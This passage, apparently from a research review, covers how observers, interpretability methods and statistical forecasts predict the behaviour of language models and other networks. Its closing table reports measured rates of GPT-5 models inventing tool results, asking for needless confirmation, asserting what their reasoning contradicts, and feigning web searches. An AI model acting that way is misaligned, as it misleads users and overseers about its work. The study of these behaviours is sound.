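Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested prediction in that setting. Their software, CHIVE, uses one language model to find surprising behaviour in another model's responses, mostly to prompts from real users. It then edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the parameters were renamed "a" and "b".

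The observer saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. To make the correct answers clear, Karvonen and colleagues used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. The edits with little effect were still plausible, because the investigating model had chosen them for testing.

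As the observer, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted Gemma's behaviour correctly about 73% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did similarly well. Adding three tools that read Gemma's internal activations did not improve any observer's predictions. The test left out behaviour that changed for no apparent reason after small changes of wording, so accuracy on all surprising behaviour could be lower.

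Some of the failures involved changing a single word. In an earlier run of the test, Gemma had to write an introduction for the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected" and invented a story about the actor's secret charity work. Changing "Crew" to "Fans" removed the charity story, but the observer had predicted only a 34% chance that the change would make a difference.

Karvonen and colleagues also used the results of these experiments to train models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak observers predict the effects of new edits but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims were often wrong. Explanations that help with patient records may therefore be of little use in open conversation, especially to an observer that already predicts well without them.

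### A model that predicts itself

An observer can also ask the model what it would do. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider that has studied that behaviour. If it can, it has *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that is unavailable to outside observers.

The questions were about properties of a model's response instead of the response itself. For example, a model given the words "Early in 1931, the" might continue with "Kingdom of Nejd". In a separate conversation, it has to predict what the second character of its continuation would be, and the right answer is "i". Other questions were about whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the option that makes more money. The model had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

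Without extra training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer for each type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on sets of prompts that had not appeared in training, though the types of question had. For example, a model trained to predict the second character of its continuations of Wikipedia articles might be tested on predicting the second character when it continues a list of animals.

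The main experiment compared two observers of the same actor:

1. The first model, M1, trains on examples of its own behaviour.
2. A second model, M2, trains on the same number and mix of examples of M1's behaviour.
3. Both predict M1's responses to new prompts.

M1 predicted its own behaviour more accurately than M2 predicted it, across various pairs of models. When M1 was Llama 3.1 70B and M2 was GPT-4o, the generally stronger model, M1 was 17 percentage points more accurate. Binder and colleagues checked that M2's disadvantage was not due to too few examples.

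They also trained M1 on another model's responses in some situations, which changed its behaviour in those situations and in others. M1's predictions followed its new behaviour without any new training in self-prediction, which a memorised description of its old behaviour could not explain.

Binder and colleagues suggest that M1 may work out its response internally, then extract the property from it. M1 can do this because it has the weights that produce the response, while M2 has to learn an approximation from examples. This would also explain some of the limits they found. The models could not predict properties of long outputs such as stories, which take many steps to produce, and even after training, GPT-4o predicted the third word of its response no better than the most-common-answer rule. Training in self-prediction also did not improve performance on related tasks, such as tests of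 self-awareness or coordinating with copies of the same model.

Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether the advantage extends to explaining or predicting more complex behaviour. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. In every model family, the model's own explanation achieved more of the possible improvement, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take this as evidence of privileged access. However, unlike M2, the outside model had not studied the actor's behaviour and was explaining its own answer. The result shows that explanations contain information about the specific model that wrote them, but an outsider with many examples of that model's behaviour might have done just as well.

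Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of prompt edits, each on data about itself and on data about the other model. Each model predicted the effects on the other as well as the other model did itself, so they found no sign of privileged access. (They list Binder and colleagues among those who found none, although Binder and colleagues' paper, *Looking Inward*, reports the opposite.) Karvonen and colleagues' question was harder to answer by internal simulation than most of Binder and colleagues' questions, which concerned a single short answer. To judge an edit, a model would have to compare how often a behaviour occurs across many long responses to two different prompts.

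This makes the two results compatible, since a model may have an advantage when it can compute the response almost immediately and lose it when the behaviour takes many steps. Neither study tested that explanation directly. The models in the later experiment were also much smaller than GPT-4o or Llama 70B, so larger models might still have an advantage on the harder task.

Training helped even without privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on tens of thousands of edits, mostly of real users' prompts. Both models then predicted the effects of edits better in new conversations, including ones from an automated tool that tests models for risky behaviour. They also improved on a separate test of predicting whether removing a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", would change the answer. Earlier methods had usually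 transferred only between similar kinds of hint. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had not been trained on their behaviour.

### Forecasts from a single run

Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before they answer, so running them repeatedly takes a lot of compute. The steps may also be a poor guide to what produced the answer, since a model can follow a hint without mentioning it. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained a network to use the record of one run without having to interpret it as an explanation.

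Their forecaster receives the prompt, the written reasoning and the final answer. One version predicts *rerun consistency*, the probability that another run on the same prompt would give the same answer. Levy and colleagues ran the actor ten times on each prompt to find the correct values. If *c* of *n* usable runs gave a particular answer, the value for each of those runs is

(c − 1) / (n − 1)

If seven of ten runs agree, each has a consistency of 6/9, or 0.67, because six of the nine other runs match it.

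The other version predicts *counterfactual sensitivity*, which is how much each part of the prompt matters to the answer. Levy and colleagues removed one piece of evidence or one statement at a time and ran the actor ten more times. If the original answer appeared in a fraction *c* of runs before the removal and *c′* after it, the sensitivity is

(c − c′) / c

with any negative value set to zero. An answer that falls from 90% of runs to 30% has a sensitivity of 0.67 to the missing part. Levy and colleagues used only prompts where one answer appeared in at least 70% of the original runs, so these forecasts concern actors that were already fairly consistent.

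The forecaster starts as a copy of the actor and then trains on the measured values. It predicts from text alone, but building it this way requires access to the actor's weights. When it started from random weights instead, it scored clearly lower on both quantities.

The main actor was OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. It answered questions from FEVEROUS (checking claims against Wikipedia), RuleTaker (logic puzzles) and TreeCut (mathematical word problems, some of them unanswerable). For the main baseline, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read the same runs and predicted the same things without being trained for the task. Levy and colleagues tested three sets of instructions in a small trial and gave each reader the set that worked best for it.

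They scored predictions by rank correlation, where 1 means putting every case in the right order and 0 means no relation between the predicted and actual order. For sensitivity, the forecaster scored 0.731, against 0.690 for Claude and 0.672 for GPT-5.4. For consistency, it led by more, with 0.571 against 0.308 and 0.305. It also beat simpler scores based on the actor's attention patterns and the probability of its answer. When OLMo read its own runs without training, it did much worse than Claude and GPT-5.4, so reading its own reasoning gave it no advantage.

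Levy and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning contains information about future behaviour that ordinary reading misses. Their comparisons support this much better for consistency than for sensitivity, which concerns which parts of a prompt matter. Without the reasoning, the consistency score fell from 0.568 to 0.316. The sensitivity score barely changed, from 0.723 to 0.714, as long as the forecaster still received the prompt again after the answer.

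All these test questions came from the same three datasets as the training questions. To test the forecaster on unfamiliar material, Levy and colleagues trained it on two datasets and tested it on the third, first without further training and then after up to about 600 training steps on the new dataset. The table shows those results alongside the scores they report separately for the two untrained readers.

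| Quantity and unfamiliar dataset | Forecaster, no further training | Forecaster, after further training | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, FEVEROUS | 0.368 | 0.641 | 0.574 | 0.621 |
| Sensitivity, RuleTaker | 0.446 | 0.661 | 0.649 | 0.601 |
| Sensitivity, TreeCut | 0.650 | 0.846 | 0.775 | 0.804 |
| Consistency, FEVEROUS | 0.242 | 0.539 | 0.607 | 0.537 |
| Consistency, RuleTaker | 0.005 | 0.438 | 0.069 | 0.245 |
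| Consistency, TreeCut | 0.118 | 0.193 | −0.043 | 0.058 |

Without further training, the forecaster did worse than both readers in five of the six comparisons, and on the logic puzzles its consistency predictions were no better than random. After further training, it beat both readers in five of the six. On a new type of task, an observer would therefore do better to use a general language model until the observer has collected enough runs to retrain the forecaster.

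Forecasters did better when the change was smaller. One trained on FEVEROUS without its claims involving numbers still beat both readers on those claims. Levy and colleagues also adapted the sensitivity forecaster to predict whether a hint had changed the actor's answer. On new wordings of the hint, it scored 0.800, compared with 0.768 for Claude and 0.732 for a forecaster trained only on hints.

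They did not test tasks that differ substantially from these three, which they note would require many more runs for training. Ten runs per prompt are also too few to measure behaviour that appears once in thousands of runs. Forecasting behaviour that rare needs a different method.

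## Predicting a network's new behaviour from its internals

An observer with a network's weights has its whole controller, which in principle removes any ambiguity about what the controller is. But the observer cannot run every input. To predict behaviour on untested inputs, it must work out which of the millions of weights matter, and find something inside the network that it can measure on familiar inputs and that is related to behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

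### A hundred networks with the same score

Networks with nearly identical test scores can have learned different rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same BERT weights and learned from the same sentence pairs. They differed only in the random starting weights of a small final layer and in the order of the training examples.

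On new pairs of the same kind, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on pairs where it is wrong to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. Under that rule, "The doctor visited the lawyer" would imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, where guessing would score 50%, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%.

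McCoy and colleagues sorted the unusual pairs into six categories, and the copies behaved fairly similarly in five of them, including two where nearly all the copies were usually wrong. An observer that had studied a few copies could therefore have predicted much of a new copy's behaviour, but not whether it would make mistakes in the sixth category, such as confusing the doctor with the lawyer.

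A network's weights contain evidence about how it will behave in new situations. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and others found that copies that used grammar and copies that relied on shared words lay in separate *basins*. Two networks are in the same basin if one's weights can be gradually changed into the other's without the error rising much. To use this for prediction, an observer would also need copies whose behaviour it already knew, to tell which behaviour each basin corresponds to.

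### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created a similar population in which they knew the competing rules beforehand. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to read a string of up to 40 brackets and answer "true" or "false". Two rules fit all the training strings:

- The counting rule answers "true" if the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
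- The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first *j* characters of a string, the counting rule requires o(n) = c(n) for the whole string of length *n*. The nesting rule also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) for every *j*.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Use |
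|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Training |
| `()))` | False | False | Training |
| `())(` | True | False | Unfamiliar test only |

The last string is a distinguishing situation. It has two opening and two closing brackets, but two of its first three brackets are closing ones.

Li and colleagues trained 270 networks with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, three strengths of weight decay (a training penalty that keeps weights small) and 15 combinations of random seeds. All of the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The unfamiliar test contained 1,000 strings like `())(`, for which a counting network always outputs "true" and a nesting network "false".

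Sixty-six networks followed the counting rule on every unfamiliar string. Twenty-eight followed the nesting rule on at least 90% of these strings, but only three followed it on all of them. Another 18, all with one layer and no weight decay, followed a third rule, answering "true" whenever the string began with an opening bracket. They could not have been using this rule on familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for about half of those whose correct answer is "false". Although nobody had designed them to, they behaved like the machines in Moore's proof, following one rule in every familiar case and another elsewhere.

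### Reading the rule from attention

A transformer's *attention heads* move information between positions in the input. Each head gives every earlier position a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines information from those positions in proportion to their weights. Li and colleagues recorded the weights at the end-of-string marker, where the network produces its answer.

Li and colleagues call a bracket a *violation* if the closing brackets up to and including it outnumber the opening ones. In `())(`, the running count of opening minus closing brackets is 1, 0, −1 and 0, so only the third bracket is a violation. A head tracks violations in a string if it gives all of them more weight than any other bracket, or gives all of them less weight than any other bracket. They call it a *hierarchical head* if it does this in at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and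 other brackets. They could look for such heads using only familiar strings, since false ones such as `()))` also contain violations.

A network has to detect violations somehow to follow the nesting rule, but it can count without locating them. Li and colleagues therefore predicted that networks with a hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule. The one-layer networks had no such head, and none of them learned the rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head answered "false" to more than half of the unfamiliar strings. But only 68% of the networks that did so had such a head, so the method missed about a third.

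These percentages should be compared with a baseline, because a network's depth and weight decay already give a lot of information about which rule it will learn. Li and colleagues compared three predictors on networks they had not used for fitting. They scored each predictor by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing scores 0.5.

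| What the observer uses | New networks, familiar training settings | New networks, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the observer had already seen networks with the same depth and weight decay, it predicted best without using their internals. The internals helped when that combination was new, because the training settings were then almost useless for prediction. The results for new combinations are more relevant to a network from an unfamiliar source, but they cover only six combinations.

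The five statistics included the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. None of them uses the idea of a violation, yet they predicted slightly better than the hierarchical heads. So an observer with enough labelled networks to learn from can predict behaviour from internals without understanding them. Looking for a hierarchical head requires less training data, but the observer must already suspect which rules the network might have learned.

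### Forming questions in English

Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 larger transformers, each with about 19 million weights, trained to turn English statements into questions. For example, the networks learned to turn "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" They could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, because these were always the same word in the training statements.

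The two rules turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into different questions. Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" All 79 networks handled familiar sentences perfectly but differed on sentences like this one.

The predictive pattern was a head in the first three layers that placed more than a fifth of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76% used the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences, and 85% of the networks that used this rule had the head. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 networks used the main-clause rule, so always predicting it would be right 67% of the time. Predicting it only for networks with the head would be right about 72% of the time. The AUROC was 0.76, so the head is informative,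 but as a yes-or-no test it is only slightly more accurate than always predicting the main-clause rule.

### Disabling the predictive heads

Researchers often test what a component does by disabling it and measuring the change in behaviour, which they call *ablation*. If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, the network should follow the rule less closely when they are disabled. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head in a bracket network spread its attention evenly over the earlier positions.

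The effect of ablation depended on the type of head. *Violation-detecting* heads always give more weight to violations, and networks that had them followed the nesting rule less often after ablation, as expected. *Sign-matching* heads attend to violations only if the final bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise attend to the other brackets. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule more often after ablation. The presence of sign-matching heads therefore predicted that a network would follow the rule, even though the heads seemed to interfere with it. Disabling one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

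The reversal appeared when Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When they instead used behaviour on familiar strings, which is all that the predicting observer sees, disabling either type of head tended to weaken the nesting rule. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on unfamiliar ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a component can accompany a rule and also work against it, but weaker evidence that the particular heads used for the predictions did so.

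Disabling the predictive heads in the question-forming networks changed the average probability of moving the main auxiliary by less than one percentage point, and all 59 networks kept perfect accuracy on familiar sentences.

In the bracket networks, disabling attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. An observer that ran this ablation only on familiar strings would have concluded that the networks hardly needed their attention patterns. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks contain backup mechanisms that compensate for the loss on familiar inputs but fail on others.

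### Checking the mechanism behind each answer

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger support for causal methods. The researchers worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion weights, and tried to predict whether each of its answers was correct.

In one task, the model reads that two people were working somewhere and that one of them decided to give something away, and it must output the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that language models solve such tasks by working out whether that name came first or second. Huang and colleagues used this in a method called *counterfactual simulation*:

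1. The observer finds the activations (the numbers a network computes while processing an input) that represent "first" or "second". Swapping these activations between two familiar sentences should change the answer in the way the mechanism predicts.
2. The observer runs the model on an unfamiliar sentence and records the same activations.
3. It copies them into the model's runs on many familiar sentences that the model had answered correctly.
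4. It measures how reliably the copied activations produce the expected name. If the unfamiliar sentence calls for the second name, the altered runs should output the second name in their own sentences.

The observer considers the original answer more likely to be correct when the result is more reliable. *Value probing*, a method that needs less compute, trains a simple classifier to read the variable from the activations and treats an uncertain reading as a sign of error.

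Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two baselines. One was the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. The other was a conventional *probe*, a classifier that learns to separate right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the last word of the prompt, whatever role those activations play. The table gives AUROC scores for one altered version of each of the five tasks. The confidence column shows the best of four variants, which favours that baseline.

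| Task | What changed | Confidence | Last-word probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a price is within a range | Currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Find the name that appears once | Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Name a city's country | Both worked examples from Suriname | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
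| Conceal knowledge of Harry Potter | Wording of the request | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of ten altered settings and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was less consistent on familiar inputs. In the price task, the last-word probe scored 0.96 on familiar prompts, against 0.91 for counterfactual simulation, but fell to 0.63 when the currency symbol changed. The probe had relied on a clue that accompanied correct answers only in the familiar prompts, as the driving network in de Haan and colleagues' example relied on a brake light.

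The city task shows the same effect as the inputs become harder. With worked examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and both confidence and counterfactual simulation scored 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and confidence scored 0.74, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93.

However, unlike the forecast in the bracket experiment, the method needs the model's activations on the unfamiliar input and, in practice, the model's answer. It can therefore help an observer who doesn't know the right answer, but not one who wants to avoid running the model. It also depends on earlier research into how the model solves the task. For the exam questions, which cover subjects from algebra to law, the known mechanism concerned only the multiple-choice format, and the advantage was small.

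The tests also contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, whereas errors are often rare. Suppose a method catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers. If 4% of answers are wrong, as in one of the Harry Potter settings, only about 27% of the answers it flags will be wrong.

### Prediction and causal understanding

Li and colleagues compare many networks and ask which rule each one learned, while Huang and colleagues compare many inputs to one network and ask which answers are correct. A feature can be useful for one purpose and not the other, which may be why the two studies seem to disagree about whether a feature has to cause behaviour to predict it.

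A hierarchical head can help predict which networks learn to nest if it develops more often in those networks, whether or not it causes the nesting. Li and colleagues compare this to genetic studies that link red hair with tolerance of painkillers. Hair colour can help predict a patient's response even if it has no effect on the drug. Such a prediction may fail for networks trained in another way, because it depends on the population. The fall in AUROC from 0.85 to 0.73 in unfamiliar training settings is consistent with this.

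To compare inputs, the observer needs a feature that varies with the network's success on each one. A feature that helps produce the answer is a good candidate, and Huang and colleagues found that such features usually predicted errors more reliably than others when the inputs changed. But they also found features in early layers that had strong causal effects and still predicted errors poorly. They suggest the model computes these features easily whether or not its final answer is right.

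So causing behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting it, although it seems to be a good guide when only the task's wording or details change. The distinction matters more when someone wants to change the network, because an engineer who tried to strengthen the nesting rule by adding sign-matching heads might weaken it. Neither study applied both methods to the same networks, which would be the most direct way to compare the methods.

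### Simplified networks that fail elsewhere

Researchers usually simplify a network before studying it, for example by reducing its activations to a few dimensions or sorting them into groups. The simplified network is a good basis for prediction only if it still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this on small transformers that had learned to close brackets of 20 different types. They simplified the numbers that determine where the second layer attends. When they kept only four dimensions, the simplified network and the original made the same prediction almost every time on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified network often made different predictions. An observer that relied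 on the simplified network would have predicted failures that did not happen.

Another simplification would have led an observer to the opposite error, expecting too few mistakes. Friedman and colleagues forced the network to attend to a single bracket instead of spreading its attention. This version matched the original on new arrangements, but when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75% of the time.

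The usual way of reducing dimensions keeps the directions in which the activations vary most, which may not be the ones that most affect behaviour. Suppose the lamp robot's network stores the lamp's position as +10 or −10 and the presence of a cable on the floor as +1 or −1, with each value equally common. The variances are 100 and 1, so the lamp's direction accounts for 99% of the total. A simplified network that keeps only this direction will look accurate if the recordings contain few situations where the cable affects the robot's path, but it will fail when the robot's behaviour depends on the cable.

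*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. When its internal representation was reduced to two dimensions, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to identify the hard feature better than chance.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps were larger for predictions that required a precise rule, such as matching a bracket, and smaller where several nearby clues could indicate the right character. A simplified network, like a distilled copy, can therefore do well on familiar data and still predict the original's behaviour poorly on unfamiliar data.

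### Larger models

There is much less evidence from large language models. The bracket experiment relied on knowing the possible rules and training hundreds of networks, and neither is realistic for a model that costs millions of dollars to train. Li and colleagues add that single attention heads tend to matter less in larger models. They also cite several studies in which features that influenced behaviour on one set of inputs did not influence it on another.

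Huang and colleagues tried their method on a model with 13 billion weights, but only on familiar versions of the city task. It scored 0.88, compared with 0.65 for the best confidence score. They did not run it on a model with 70 billion weights because the many altered runs needed for each prediction would have taken too much computing power. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, tools for reading Gemma's activations did not help the observers.

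A competition now under way should provide a broader test. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, propose using problems and models from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for programs that solve competition mathematics. Each case consists of a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem. Entrants must predict whether the model will still be right after the change, and their score is the percentage of cases they label correctly. A case is labelled "not robust" if the model fails on most of the changed versions. The organisers leave out cases where the model's behaviour is inconsistent.

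Mathematicians have written each solution as a short program, so the organisers can change the numbers in a problem and calculate the new answer. They can also rename variables, add irrelevant information, introduce typos or remove a fact so that the problem has no solution. In examples the organisers selected, rewording a geometry problem reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and typos in another problem reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%.

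The organisers tested two baselines on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with eight billion weights. A probe of its activations at the last word of the problem was right 58.37% of the time (±7.5 points). Guessing would score 50%, so the probe's advantage is uncertain. A classifier that used signs of the model's confidence during its written reasoning reached 69.23% (±10.13 points). The organisers report no score for a rule that uses only the type of change, which would be a useful baseline because some changes probably cause many more failures than others.

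Entrants may use weights, activations, word probabilities or any statistics about the model's outputs. A high score would therefore show that someone can predict which solutions are robust, but not necessarily that looking inside the model helped. The private test has about 240 cases, so a score of 70% would have a margin of error of roughly six points, and probably more because the cases come from only 30 problems. The organisers plan to publish the final results on 1 December 2026.

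## Forecasts compared with behaviour in real use

Predicting behaviour in real use is a harder test than the mathematics challenge, because drivers, pedestrians and chatbot users create situations that nobody designed, while the challenge's organisers decide how each problem will change. An observer has to commit to a forecast and then compare it with what happened.

### Road users in other cities

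A self-driving car has to forecast where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will be a few seconds from now. Most recent systems use a neural network, which receives each road user's recent positions, speed and heading, usually with a map of the lanes. The network produces several possible paths with a probability for each, since a car approaching a junction may turn or go straight on. Recordings of pedestrians often have no lane map, so forecasts made from them depend more on recent movement and the people nearby.

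The networks learn from large collections of recorded traffic. One collection, Argoverse 2, holds 250,000 scenes, each with a map and 11 seconds of movement, according to the survey *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). In *UniTraj* (2024), Feng, Bahari and colleagues converted Argoverse 2 and two other collections, nuScenes and Waymo, to a common format, then trained networks on one collection and tested them on the others. Each network was given two seconds of a vehicle's movement and predicted six possible paths for the next six seconds.

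The score is the distance in metres between the vehicle's real end point and the nearest of the six predicted ones, plus a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability the network gave to the predicted path ending there. If the nearest end point is 2 metres away and its path has a probability of 40%, the score is 2 + 0.36 = 2.36. A lower score is better. The table shows the results for MTR, one of the three networks tested.

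| Training data | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

When networks were tested on a collection they had not been trained on, their errors were between 8% higher and about three and a half times higher than those of the network trained on that collection. Waymo's data, the largest collection, transferred best. It still did when Feng and colleagues trained a smaller network on 30,000 examples from each collection, so variety probably matters as well as size.

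Some of the loss could come from differences in how the three teams recorded traffic. To check this, Feng and colleagues compared cities within a fourth collection. When tested in Pittsburgh, a network trained there scored 2.4, while networks trained in Boston and Singapore scored 4.1 and 4.9. People drive on the left in Singapore, but that cannot explain the score of the network trained in Boston.

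*HetroD* (2026) extended the comparison to drone recordings of dense, mixed traffic. The MTR network scored 6.76 on these recordings after training on nuScenes and 6.71 after training on part of Waymo (lower is better). Another network, Wayformer, did better on nuScenes when trained on the Waymo data than when trained on nuScenes itself (2.67 against 2.99), but worse on the mixed traffic (10.75 against 9.37). Data that transfers well between similar roads may therefore help little with a different kind of traffic.

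An observer can partly predict such losses. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, trained a network to summarise traffic scenes as lists of numbers. They then compared the summaries across 552 pairs of training and test data drawn from 24 datasets. Smaller differences were associated with better transfer. Their measure can change when the training and test datasets are swapped, which fits results like MTR's, where training on Waymo's data worked well for nuScenes but not the reverse. However, the summarising network had trained on all 24 datasets, so a city absent from its training data would be a harder test.

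### Low averages and rare manoeuvres

A forecaster can have a low average error and still predict poorly the manoeuvres that matter most for safety. MTR's average error score on nuScenes is 2.86, but its score is 2.58 for straight paths and 8.13 for right U-turns. Straight paths make up 54% to 68% of the three datasets, and U-turns are very rare. If one path in 200 were a right U-turn, predicting all of them perfectly would lower the average by only 0.04.

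The score also barely penalises a forecaster for treating the correct path as unlikely. A network that gives that path a probability of 5% receives a penalty of 0.90, less than the penalty for being one metre out. Such a low probability would matter much more for a car that has to choose its own route.

Training on all three collections reduced the error for right U-turns from 8.13 to 2.98. Feng and colleagues write that it helped with every type of path, although the error they report for stationary vehicles rose slightly, from 2.15 to 2.23. They also grouped cases by how far a simple extrapolation of the vehicle's recent motion missed its end point. Where it missed by 30 to 50 metres, the extra data cut the network's error from 4.52 to 2.97. In the most unusual cases, where it missed by 50 to 100 metres, the error hardly changed (4.25 to 4.20).

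### Extrapolating to rare responses

Developers may test a language model on a few thousand prompts before release, while users send billions a day. A harmful response that never appears in testing can therefore appear in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this risk from the probability that each test prompt produces the harmful response. A prompt that gets a safe answer on one run may still have a small probability of getting a harmful one.

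Let p(n) be the probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. Results from the statistics of extreme values suggest that, for large *n*,

−ln p(n) = C · n^(−k)

where *C* and *k* are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate both from the ten riskiest prompts in the sample, then calculate p(n) for a much larger number of prompts.

Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a probability p of at least 0.03% of getting a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1.8%. At these two thresholds, −ln p is about 8 and 4, so it halves when the number of prompts increases tenfold. It should therefore be about 2 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1 for one in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 14% and 37%. Even the riskiest prompt in the test sample would almost always get a safe answer, but the forecast is that 100,000 prompts will include one that gets a harmful answer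 more than a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The figure across all sample sizes and models was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a baseline that fitted a standard curve to the whole sample. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, because the test measured the chance of one exact sentence. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the baseline did so in 72%, which matters to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

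In a smaller, more realistic test, any answer that contained a key piece of information counted. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

These forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. That was true by design in these experiments, because a language model wrote both sets from the same instructions and only the number of prompts changed. In real use, people find new uses for a model, and those trying to misuse it change their approach when one fails. The method also works only if risk rises gradually from prompt to prompt. It could not forecast that a combination lock would open, because every wrong code has zero probability of opening it, so there is no trend to extend.

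### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Developers can test a new model on conversations that people have already had instead of inventing prompts. OpenAI described an early form of this method in December 2025, calling it "production evaluations". In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested it on successive versions of GPT-5. They took a conversation with the old model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next response. A language model then checked the responses for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. After release, the researchers applied the same checks to real conversations with the new model.

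The actor in this test was therefore new, but the situations were similar to those it would encounter in real use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after its release but before looking at the outcomes. The table shows four of the 20 rates, per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Old model (GPT-5.2), observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents the results of using a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
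| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presents information as true although its written reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Uses a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

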